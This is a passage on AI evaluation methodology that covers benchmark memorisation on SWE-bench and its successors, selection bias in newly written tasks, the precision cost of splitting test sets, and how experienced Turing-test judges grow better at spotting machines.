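*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screens SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorisation and leaves the flagged ones out of its headline scores. Switching to another public benchmark may help only briefly. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026. By October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) had repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, and leading systems could solve almost all of the new version. Its designers acknowledge that they can't stop models from memorising the public repairs during training.

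New questions can also be unfair to the models used to select them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has experts write original tasks, then selects ones that are difficult for current leading models. Some of those models will have failed partly through bad luck, so the selection puts them at a disadvantage against later models that weren't used in it.

The textbook recommends keeping several test sets and letting developers practise on each one after its official round. Dividing the questions this way makes each result less precise. For a system with a 70% success rate, the standard error is 1.0 percentage points on 2,000 questions used together, but 2.05 on each of four sets of 500.

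### Judges who learn

Taking part in a test also changes its human judges. In Jones and Bergen's online Turing test, experienced players were better at recognising machines, so a judge who has already taken part is not equivalent to a new one. Replacing the judges every year doesn't fully solve the problem, because each new panel will probably have heard more about chatbots than the last.

Suppose a model passes as human in 50% of conversations with new judges. A year later, the same judges accept its successor as human in only 40%. The successor may be worse, or the judges may have become better at spotting models. If they also talk to the old model again, without knowing which model is which, and now accept it in 35% of conversations, the successor is probably the better imitator. Evaluators also need some new judges, because the experienced panel can compare the two models but can no longer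 show how either would do with a first-time judge.
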